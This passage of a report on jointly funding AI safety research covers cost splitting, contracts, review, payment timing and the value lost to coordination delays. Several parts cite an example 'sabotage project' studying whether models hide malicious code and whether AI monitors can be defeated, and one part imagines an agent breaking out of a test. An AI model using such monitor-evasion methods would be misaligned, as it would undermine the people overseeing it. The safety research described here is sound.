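The funders can reduce the university's shortfall by dividing the budget by type of cost instead of splitting every item in half. British universities charge most overheads according to the number of research staff on a project, so the £250,000 of computing in the example would carry no overheads of its own. If the foundation pays for all the computing, UKRI takes the remaining £250,000 of direct costs and the £300,000 of overheads, and pays 80% of that total, or £440,000. The shortfall drops from £205,000 to £110,000, but UKRI pays £120,000 more than before, so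 it would have to agree that this is a fair use of public money. The foundation may be less flexible, since Coefficient describes its limit on overheads for universities as non-negotiable.

### Ownership and publication

Alignment Project grantees own what they produce, but they give the project a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use it and let others use it. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that in the multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences typically makes its awards as gifts and doesn't seek ownership of the results. A laboratory can accept both sets of terms, but it would have trouble adding an investor who wanted exclusive rights, because the Alignment Project could license the same invention to a competitor.

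Funders supporting the same project need a single publication rule, because each paper has to satisfy all of them. UKRI requires grant holders to publish in line with normal academic practice and accepts a temporary delay for commercial or collaborative arrangements. The Alignment Project decides on restrictions case by case. If the sabotage project might produce a method for defeating AI monitors, the funders should agree in advance who can ask the laboratory to withhold details and for how long.

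The application itself may expose sensitive material, because UKRI makes the contents of funded proposals public and evaluators on Lightcone Commons may show applications to outside referees. The platform advises applicants to leave out highly sensitive material and ask evaluators to contact them for it. The laboratory could do the same with every funder.

### Review and conflicts of interest

The Alignment Project has fixed criteria and an independent panel, while Lightcone Commons sets no required criteria, lets evaluators use pseudonyms and pays them a share of the money they direct. A public funder would find it hard to rely on Lightcone Commons evaluations alone. It can't check a pseudonymous reviewer for conflicts of interest, and its auditors would probably object to a reviewer who earns more by recommending larger grants.

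The foundation could accept the institute's panel much more easily. As with a lead agency, it only has to trust the reviewers' standards, and it can still read the proposals itself. The funders need a common definition of a conflict of interest, such as having employed an applicant or published with one in the past three years. A longer period would exclude more of the biased reviewers, but in a field this small it could also exclude most of the people who understand the work.

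### Security and fraud checks

Before funding an American charity, Coefficient usually checks only that the tax authority's database lists it as an active public charity. If money is going abroad, Coefficient also checks key staff and board members against US sanctions lists. The Alignment Project examines the legal registration and finances of every applicant, and runs each one through Spotlight, a British government tool for checking grant applicants.

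UKRI expects much more from the university, which must investigate its partners before they start work and again if the risks change, comply with export controls and national security law, and have a security plan with relevant certification. Applicants can include the cost of specific research security requirements in their budgets.

One funder can't simply adopt the result of another's check on an applicant, because each has to satisfy its own country's law. But funders can collect the applicant's accounts, registration documents and list of directors once and share them with the applicant's permission. They should also decide what happens if an applicant passes one funder's check and fails another's, since the funder that rejects it may not be free to explain why.

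### Payment, end dates and reports

The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on its milestones. If the institute's $450,000 half of the $900,000 sabotage project is spread evenly over two years, the laboratory spends $18,750 each month before claiming it back. With a two-month wait for repayment, it needs $37,500 in hand. A university can manage this, but a new nonprofit may not be able to. A foundation that pays up front can solve the problem by letting the grantee spend some of the foundation's money first.

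Schmidt Sciences funds large projects through a series of one-year gifts, and doesn't guarantee the later ones. UKRI requires the university to secure commitments for whatever part of the full cost UKRI doesn't cover before the project starts. A two-year project funded by both would therefore not meet this requirement unless Schmidt Sciences paid its share for both years at the outset or the university promised to cover the second. Schmidt Sciences sometimes pays for several years upfront, for example when a university can't legally hire a postdoctoral researcher without the full salary.

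Financial years can cause delays too. The British government's ends on 31 March, so if a foundation approves its half of a joint grant in December, the government's half may not be available until April. The Alignment Project asked applicants to say if they needed to start in a later financial year.

The funders should also choose the same end date. Since April 2026, UKRI has normally limited extensions to six months in total unless the delay involves a reason such as illness or parental leave. It counts slow recruitment and visa delays towards the six months, and it won't normally extend a grant just so that linked projects can finish together. If the foundation gives the laboratory an extra year, the half of the work that UKRI funds may still have to stop.

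Funders can keep their reports separate, though these take up researchers' time. UKRI requires a statement of spending within three months of the end of a grant. If the statement is late, UKRI recovers 20% of what the university spent, and after six months it recovers everything. Coefficient mostly follows progress through phone calls and direct questions. One of the charities that pay Coefficient's grants requires formal reports when it takes expenditure responsibility, but Coefficient rarely sees them and advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. A joint scheme could ask for one scientific report that every funder accepts and let each funder collect its own financial statement.

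### What has to match

Partners in a joint call must use the same scope, deadline and decision rule. For example, Schmidt Sciences and its partners published one list of exclusions for the multi-agent call: research on the safety of single agents, purely conceptual or policy work, and simple game-theory models with no credible way to extend the results to real AI agents. If one partner still welcomed single-agent research, some applicants would spend weeks on proposals the others had already ruled out.

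If two funders have different deadlines, one may finish choosing before the other has seen all the proposals. Different decision rules can also produce different winners from the same scores. If the foundation funds the ten highest-ranked proposals and the institute funds everything that scores at least 7 out of 10, a proposal in twelfth place with a score of 7.5 gets only the institute's half of the money.

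For review, the funders only need to accept each other's process. The institute can use a formal panel while the foundation relies on two staff members, as long as both agree on how to combine the results. Contracts, payment schedules and financial reports can differ if the laboratory can comply with all of them at once. Eligibility rules can also differ if at least one funder can pay each winner in full.

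### Four ways to arrange the contracts

Under a single lead contract, the laboratory signs with one funder, and the other funders pay their shares to that funder. This is easiest for the laboratory, which follows one set of rules and writes one report. The lead funder bears most of the administrative cost and needs the legal power to accept the others' money. The other funders usually have no direct claim against the laboratory if it misuses their money, and they depend on the lead funder to keep the grant going. UKRI, for instance, can end a grant at any time with reasonable notice.

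A lead contract can also be awkward for partner laboratories. Every subcontract under a UKRI grant must carry exactly the same terms as the grant, so an American partner would have to accept English law and any later changes in UKRI's policies. Coefficient doesn't let the main grantee charge overheads on money it passes to partners, so a university that manages a large team may have to pay for that management itself.

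With parallel contracts, each funder signs its own agreement and pays its own share. No funder has to change its standard terms or give money to another, so this is the natural choice for a government and an American foundation. However, the laboratory has to deal with two lawyers, two payment schedules and two audits. The main danger is that one agreement falls through after the other has started. The funders can prevent this by making each contract take effect only when both are signed, with a date after which either can withdraw.

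A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement between the funders about who will do what. It usually accompanies parallel contracts and covers each funder's contribution, the decision rule, what information they will share and how a funder can leave. It takes little beyond staff and legal time. But most memoranda aren't legally binding, so the institute couldn't force the foundation to pay. Applicants also need to know how the funders have divided the work. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) included a section on the responsibilities of the institute and its partner research council.

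An intermediary handles contracts and payments for several funders. Lightcone Commons has a nonprofit for charitable donations and a company that signs contracts with recipients that aren't charities. Its standard platform fee would be $27,000 on the sabotage project. An intermediary is most useful to donors with few staff or to recipients that a foundation can't easily pay.

However, it adds another organisation that can refuse a grant or shut down, as the AI Safety Fund's first administrator did. It also doesn't free a public funder from its own duties. ARIA, for example, must approve every subcontractor in advance, so it would still want to know where the money was going.

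For a single project with two funders, parallel contracts and a two-page memorandum are probably the best default. A lead contract makes more sense when there are many small grants, because its setup cost is spread across all of them.

### A checklist before agreeing to co-fund

1. Which legal body will pay each share, and can it make a binding promise?
2. If one funder will hold another's money, may it accept that money on the conditions attached?
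3. Could both funders pay a British university, an American nonprofit, a start-up and an independent researcher in India? If not, who will cover the ones that only one of them can pay?
4. Has each funder confirmed in writing that the other's grant won't count as double funding?
5. How much of the overheads will neither funder pay, and has the university agreed to find that sum?
6. Can the laboratory publish its results under both sets of terms, and who can ask for a delay?
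7. Do both funders know who the reviewers are and accept the same rule on conflicts of interest?
8. How long will the slowest legal check take, and can work begin before it is finished?
9. Is the money for every year committed, with the same end date in both contracts?
10. If one funder withdraws, will the other pay for the whole project, shrink it or stop?

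## What coordination costs in time, and when the wait is worth it

The foundation and the institute may not sign contracts for the sabotage project until a year after they first discuss a joint call. Either funder acting alone would have needed much of that time. Coordination adds the rest, and whether the extra wait is worth it depends on how quickly the research loses value and how much better the joint decision is.

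### Where the time goes

A joint call has five stages that take time: agreeing on the call, waiting for the deadline, reviewing the proposals, getting each partner's approval and arranging the contracts.

Funders agree on a call before it opens, so published timetables usually leave out the time this takes. The Humanity AI coalition's public dates give a rare indication of it. Ten foundations launched the coalition in October 2025, and it announced its first grants seven months later, on 12 May 2026. Griffin (2026), in *Humanity AI's First $18M*, notes that twelve organisations received $500,000 each "with no apparent competitive solicitation", so reviewing applications can't explain the gap. Humanity AI (2026) announced its open call on 10 September, about eleven months after the launch. Some of that time probably went on ordinary work such as hiring staff.

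How long an applicant waits for a deadline depends on when the proposal is ready. If a funder holds a round every *T* months and takes *p* months to decide after each deadline, and proposals arrive evenly through the year, the average wait for a decision is *T*/2 + *p* months and the longest is *T* + *p*. Lightcone Commons planned quarterly rounds with two months between deadline and decision, so the average wait would be three and a half months and the longest five. A laboratory that applied on 24 August 2026, the day after the first deadline, could expect an answer around 23 January 2027.

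One reader of *Lightcone Commons* complained that this was slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that the average wait would fall to about two months after the first round, and to two or three weeks if the platform moved to monthly rounds, which he hoped to do in early 2027. By the formula, an average of two months requires evaluators to finish within about two weeks of each quarterly deadline. Monthly rounds would leave them less than a week, which they could manage only by reading applications as they arrive.

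Partners' approvals can add time even after everyone has read the proposals. On Lightcone Commons, for example, a late change by one funder can reopen a nearly finished round. The platform tells applicants to expect their money within a month after the recommendations, but it gives funders two months to send it.

### How long the schemes took

The table compares the wait between deadline and decision, which is the easiest part to document. Some of the dates are promises.

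| Scheme | Deadline | Decision | Wait after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 10 September 2025 | First 60 awards announced in February 2026 | About 5 months |
| Multi-agent safety call | August 2026 | No awards announced by early December | More than 3 months |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 23 August 2026 | Planned for 23 October, made by 14 November | 2 months planned, 12 weeks at most |
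| Astralis and Macroscopic call | 23 October 2026 | Promised by 18 December | Up to 8 weeks |
| grantmaking.ai round | 13 July 2026 | Promised by 28 July | 15 days |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | 17 May 2026 | No awards announced by 1 November | More than 5 months |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | Varies | Promised within 3 months | Up to 3 months |
| BlueDot, grants up to $20,000 | None | Average of 5 days | 5 days from application |

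The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and gave applicants six weeks to apply. The process took six to seven months from launch to announcement. The multi-agent call opened on 11 June 2026, almost six months before early December.

The AI Safety Fund was slower. It still hadn't announced the winners of its late-2024 calls when its administrator announced its own closure in June 2025. The handover to the Frontier Model Forum probably added to the delay. A joint scheme that depends on one small organisation can lose months if that organisation closes.

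Two arrangements in the field are much faster. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round with three named reviewers and grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which explains how it could promise decisions in 15 days. Longview's pooled Emerging Challenges Fund can act on urgent opportunities "within days", according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Its donors hand over grant decisions when they give, so coordinating them takes almost no time once the fund exists.

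### How much of the wait comes from coordination

Public funders are slow even without partners. The US National Science Foundation has long aimed to give three-quarters of its applicants a decision within six months, so the Alignment Project's five months would be unremarkable for a government agency working alone. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the applications for the multi-agent call, also went more than five months without announcing awards from a call it ran alone. The multi-agent call's slow pace may therefore have more to do with who runs it than with the number of partners.

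Lightcone Commons says the average charitable grant application takes more than six months to process. It gives no source for the figure and offers a faster alternative itself, so the claim is weak evidence about other funders.

A better test would compare a joint call with a call that the same host ran alone, for grants of similar size. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI safety, but funders can estimate the delay from the time taken by steps that a single funder wouldn't need. If the institute would take five months alone and the joint version takes eight from first conversation to signed contracts, coordination adds three months.

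### How much better the joint decision has to be

Suppose a project's value halves every *h* months that it starts late, and coordination delays it by *d* months. The delay multiplies its value by 2^(−*d*/*h*). If coordination also raises the project's value by a fraction *g*, through a better choice of project or a better plan, the wait is worthwhile when

(1 + *g*) × 2^(−*d*/*h*) > 1,

which means that *g* must be greater than 2^(*d*/*h*) − 1. The next table shows the improvement needed.

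| Value halves every | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12% | 41% | 100% |
| 12 months | 6% | 19% | 41% |
| 24 months | 3% | 9% | 19% |
| 60 months | 1% | 4% | 7% |

The formula also gives the longest wait that a known improvement can justify, *h* × log₂(1 + *g*). If a joint panel would choose projects that are 20% better, the funders can justify waiting about six months when value halves every two years, but only seven weeks when it halves every six months.

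Waiting has to benefit the field, because a single funder can gain from a delay that does harm overall. In the sabotage example, each funder values the project at $1.2 million. If the foundation pays the full $900,000 today, it gains $300,000 and the institute gains $1.2 million. Suppose the foundation instead waits three months to get the institute to pay half, and the project's value halves every six months. The project is then worth about $849,000 to each funder, and each gains about $399,000 after paying $450,000. The foundation is $99,000 better off, but the institute is $801,000 worse off. Splitting the cost only moves money between the funders, while the delay makes the research less valuable to both.

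So the foundation shouldn't count its own savings when it asks whether a delay is good for AI safety. It can count better selection, an improved research plan, or a project that neither funder would have paid for alone. In the last case, the project wouldn't happen without the wait, so almost any wait is worthwhile if the research will still be useful by then.

In the model, value declines smoothly, but in practice it often doesn't. A test of a new AI model may be useful until the company releases it and much less useful the day after. A briefing for a government that is drafting a law can lose its value just as suddenly. Funders should treat such dates as deadlines, because a project that misses one by even a week may be worth much less.

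Better AI tools may occasionally let a laboratory do the same work for less money next year, which would offset some of the value lost through delay. This applies mainly to routine programming and analysis, since a laboratory can't use next year's tools to advise on this year's release.

### Which research ages quickly

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate of doubling, time horizons grow by almost 80% during a three-month delay. The Alignment Project took at most seven months, long enough for time horizons to nearly quadruple.

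METR's figure of 3.6 months measures how fast models improve, whereas *h* measures how fast a piece of research loses value. Research on one model often applies to its successors, so 3.6 months is the wrong value for *h*. With that value, a three-month wait would need a 78% improvement, which would rule out most joint calls for theory that may matter for decades. But at the rate models are improving, work tied to particular models does need a quick decision.

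Tests of current models are the clearest example of research that can become less useful during a wait. If a laboratory proposes to measure whether today's leading model can hide malicious code, the model's developer may have replaced it before a joint panel meets. The test stays useful for longer than the score, provided it remains difficult enough for new models.

Parts of the sabotage project lose value at different rates. Suppose a third of its value is in results about particular models, which halves every six months, a third is in a set of test tasks, which halves every year, and a third is in a general detection method, which halves every two years. After a three-month delay, 82% of the value is left, so coordination has to improve the project by 22% to make up for the wait. These rates are guesses, but to make them the funders have to decide which parts of a project are urgent. They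 could pay for the test tasks now and leave the detection method to the joint call.

Theory usually stays useful for a long time. The economists whom the Alignment Project funds to study rules and incentives for AI systems would lose little by starting three months later, since their results don't depend on a particular model. A delay also does little harm to training researchers, because they can use what they learn for as long as people work in the field.

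However, research that stays relevant for years can still arrive too late. A proof about training methods helps only if developers have it before they train the systems it concerns. In its call on middle powers, the Astralis Foundation expects AI systems that can automate AI research within a decade and sees a serious possibility that they will come much sooner. If those systems are five years away and a theory programme needs four years to produce anything usable, a six-month delay uses up half of the one-year margin. Funders who expect very fast progress should therefore want theory funded quickly too, unless they think it will still matter after such systems exist.

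The money can also lose value while funders deliberate. Chen (2026) points out in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much AI safety funding comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. Chen asks how likely those companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher. At 10%, the chance of a crash during any three months is about 1.3%, and the expected loss over that period is about 1% of the money. That is too small to be the deciding factor in whether to run a joint call, but it is a reason for funders to set the cash aside once they have promised it.

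### Fast Grants

Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants, a well-known experiment in quick science funding, in April 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic. They later described it in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021). Scientists could request $10,000 to $500,000 with a form that took less than half an hour to fill in. The organisers made their first decisions within 48 hours, but later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers wanted to look at earlier results.

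Fast Grants received about 4,000 serious applications in its first week and eventually made more than 260 grants worth over $50 million. At most about 6.5% of applicants succeeded, slightly below the Alignment Project's rate, so Fast Grants didn't save time by approving nearly everyone.

Fast Grants pooled money from donors including Arnold Ventures, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Schmidt Futures and several technology founders. The donors let the programme's reviewers choose the grants, and an existing grant programme at George Mason University's Mercatus Center made the payments. Even with many donors, Fast Grants could make decisions in two days, which would almost certainly have been impossible if each donor had needed to approve each grant.

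In a survey of recipients, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. Both results favour the scheme, but the organisers had just funded the respondents, which may have biased their answers. The organisers also had no comparison group of rejected applicants, who might have found other funding within weeks. The 64% is stronger evidence for giving the money than for giving it quickly. If no other funder would have paid, many of the same projects might still have gone ahead had the decision taken two months.

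Fast Grants is good evidence that a pooled fund can move quickly, but much weaker evidence that quick decisions are as good as slow ones. The survey did not measure how many good proposals the reviewers missed in 48 hours. Conditions were also unusual, because many biologists already had methods they could apply to a new virus at once, while a mathematician new to alignment may need weeks to find the right question.

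### What funders learned from epidemics

The harm from delay is unusually easy to see in an epidemic, because a trial can't enrol new patients once the outbreak ends. During the West African Ebola epidemic, researchers planned to enrol 200 people in a trial of an antibody treatment called ZMapp, but cases fell and they enrolled only 72. The PREVAIL II Writing Group (2016), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of ZMapp for Ebola Virus Infection*, found that 22% of the treated patients died, compared with 37% of the others, but the trial was too small to settle whether the drug worked. The trial shows how much a late start can limit research, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from coordination, and negotiations between funders were not the main reason that research started late in that epidemic.

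Research funders formed a network, GloPID-R, in 2013, aiming to start an effective research response within 48 hours of a serious outbreak. GloPID-R and the World Health Organization brought scientists and funders together on 11 and 12 February 2020 to agree on research priorities, about six weeks after China reported the first COVID-19 cases. Most funders then ran their own calls. Sharing priorities took weeks rather than months, and funders could spend money before the meeting.

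Public bodies can also run a joint call quickly. Two British funders, UKRI and the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), opened one in early February and announced the first awards on 23 March, about seven weeks later. The European Commission, acting alone with a budget its member states had already agreed, opened an emergency call on 30 January and chose 17 projects by 6 March, five weeks later. The calls differed in other ways, but the gap of about two weeks suggests that adding a second funder needn't add months when both funders already know each other and have money ready.

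One of the British awards went to RECOVERY, a trial that compared several treatments in hospitals across the country under one set of rules. In June 2020, it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Most trials were far less informative. Bugin and Woodcock (2021), in *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials*, found that only about 5% of 2,895 trial arms (groups of patients receiving a particular treatment) were randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer.

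The strongest evidence from epidemics in favour of coordination is that hundreds of teams started quickly and split the patients between them, so many trials were too small to be useful. Waiting a few weeks to combine ten small trials would have been worthwhile if it had produced one clear result instead of ten inconclusive ones. AI safety research has fewer cases like this because two laboratories can usually study the same model without using it up. The closest parallels to the limited supply of patients are scarce computing time, access to unreleased models and the attention of the few people qualified to check the results.

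### Paying before the decision

An advance grant lets work begin while the funders are still deciding. On Lightcone Commons, a funder can give a trusted person, called a direct grantor, a budget they can spend immediately. If the grantor gives the sabotage laboratory $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to the laboratory in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget.

| Round allocates | Returned to the grantor | New money for the laboratory | Laboratory's total |
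|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | $10,000 | $890,000 | $900,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

If the round funds the project in full, the advance gets the laboratory its money sooner without changing the total. If the round rejects the project, the grantor bears the whole $10,000 loss. A grantor who estimates a 70% chance of full repayment, and otherwise expects nothing back, has an expected loss of $3,000.

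Repayment also lets a small budget fund more advances. If 70% of a $50,000 budget comes back after each round and the grantor spends it again, the budget eventually pays for $50,000 ÷ 0.3, or about $167,000 of advances. But grantors can protect their budgets by backing projects that the evaluators already like. Those projects may need an advance, but finding them doesn't take unusual judgement. Lightcone Commons tries to offset this by encouraging funders to give more to grantors whose choices turn out well, and to repay part of an advance when a project narrowly misses out.

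Advances save time only if someone approves them. Funders on the platform can review each one themselves, have staff use a checklist, or let the grantor act alone. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the organisers' refusal to pay some advances held up millions of dollars. Letting grantors act alone is faster, but it brings back the risk that the most optimistic person decides what gets funded. That risk is acceptable for $10,000 of computing, but much less so for research that could itself be dangerous.

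Direct grants were limited in the platform's first round. The goal is for most successful applicants in later rounds to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

A larger scheme pays whole teams while they compete. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which combines $17.25 million from the National Science Foundation with money from the technology industry. A committee gives eight teams $250,000 each to develop projects for six months before they compete for $10 million in multi-year funding. These payments total $2 million and let the teams do research while they wait. Bak-Coleman objects that the programme runs science like a startup accelerator and favours subjects that suit industry. A joint AI safety call could offer similar early payments without adopting the contest or the list of subjects.

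### Other ways to shorten the wait

Rolling applications shorten the wait only when funders also decide on a rolling basis. Astralis and Macroscopic assess proposals as they arrive, encourage people to apply early and expect to send a first response within four weeks. Lightcone Commons accepts applications at any time but decides on them in rounds, because its method of splitting costs requires comparing many projects at once. A joint call could reserve a third of its money for early decisions on exceptionally strong proposals and rank everything else together after the deadline. The partners would have to set a high standard for early awards, or they might spend the reserved money before the best proposals arrived.

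Agreeing terms beforehand leaves funders with less to do in an emergency. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, NIHR paid researchers to design a set of studies, get them approved and put them into hibernation until the next pandemic. *The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes how NIHR activated them for COVID-19. AI safety funders could prepare in the same way for an incident such as an AI agent breaking out of a test by choosing a laboratory, signing a contract and agreeing what event would release the money.

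For ordinary calls, standard contracts and an agreed rule on overheads would probably save more time than any change to the review. Funders can also run legal checks during the review. If a foundation needs 90 days to approve a foreign recipient and the review takes five months, starting the check at shortlisting adds no delay, while starting it after the final decision adds three months. With a shortlist like the Alignment Project's, the foundation would check 101 applicants to fund 60, so it should first ask which ones already have a current certificate.

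Partners can speed up approvals by agreeing that silence means consent. The host circulates the ranking, and any funder that doesn't want to pay for a project has ten working days to object. Some public bodies can't legally commit money by saying nothing, but they can authorize an official to approve grants up to a fixed amount.

*Joining an open call* avoids most of the first stage. When the Alignment Project launched, the UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join, and six had joined by the first awards. When OpenAI joined, applicants didn't have to wait for it to negotiate a scope or read 800 proposals. But a partner that joins late gives up most of its influence over the subject, so this option suits funders that mainly want to add money quickly, not those whose priorities the call leaves out.

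### When slowness is useful

Extra time is valuable if someone uses it to make better decisions, as may have happened in the four weeks that the Alignment Project's shortlisted teams spent with a research sponsor. If a project's value halves every year, a month's delay is worthwhile if it improves the project by at least 6%. Four weeks of expert advice could easily do that for an economist who has never worked on alignment. An experienced laboratory that wants to repeat an established test on a new model is less likely to gain that much, so a call could make this stage optional.

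Speed can lead funders to reject good work as well as accept bad work. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Alexander, 2025) reports that a small programme funded 42 of 654 applications and passed over some good ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth. A partner with expertise in those subjects might have helped it fund a few of them.

But a slow process isn't necessarily careful. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund complains that the rules made evaluators return to every application several times "relatively unproductively". The work took far longer than planned and still left the evaluator short of time. Before defending a three-month review, funders should find out how many hours reviewers spend reading. If each proposal gets four hours of attention in three months, it spends most of that time waiting, and more reviewers or fewer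 meetings could remove that wait without lowering the standard of review.

A two-stage review takes longer but can save applicants a great deal of work. In Bak-Coleman's example, 300 people each spend a day applying for a one-year fellowship, and together they use more research time than the fellowship provides. If a full Alignment Project proposal takes ten working days more than an expression of interest, stopping about 700 applicants at the first stage saved 7,000 working days, or roughly 32 years of one person's work. That saving seems to justify a few extra weeks of waiting. The Astralis and Macroscopic call has an even shorter first stage, with an initial application that should take less than an hour for someone who already has an idea.

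Fairness to applicants is the best argument for a proper application period. A call that closes after a week favours people who heard about it early, have a proposal ready or know what the funder likes. Someone at a university may need approval from the finance office, and a newcomer needs time to find collaborators. Skipping the competition, as Humanity AI apparently did for its first grants, favours organisations the funders already know.

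Funders can give applicants enough time to apply without making every later stage slow. They could leave a call open for six weeks, take four weeks to review short proposals and two to approve the winners, and publish those dates at the start. Applicants would have as much time as the Alignment Project allowed, and a decision would come twelve weeks after the launch. For research that can't wait that long, one funder should pay for the urgent part at once and invite the others to join later.
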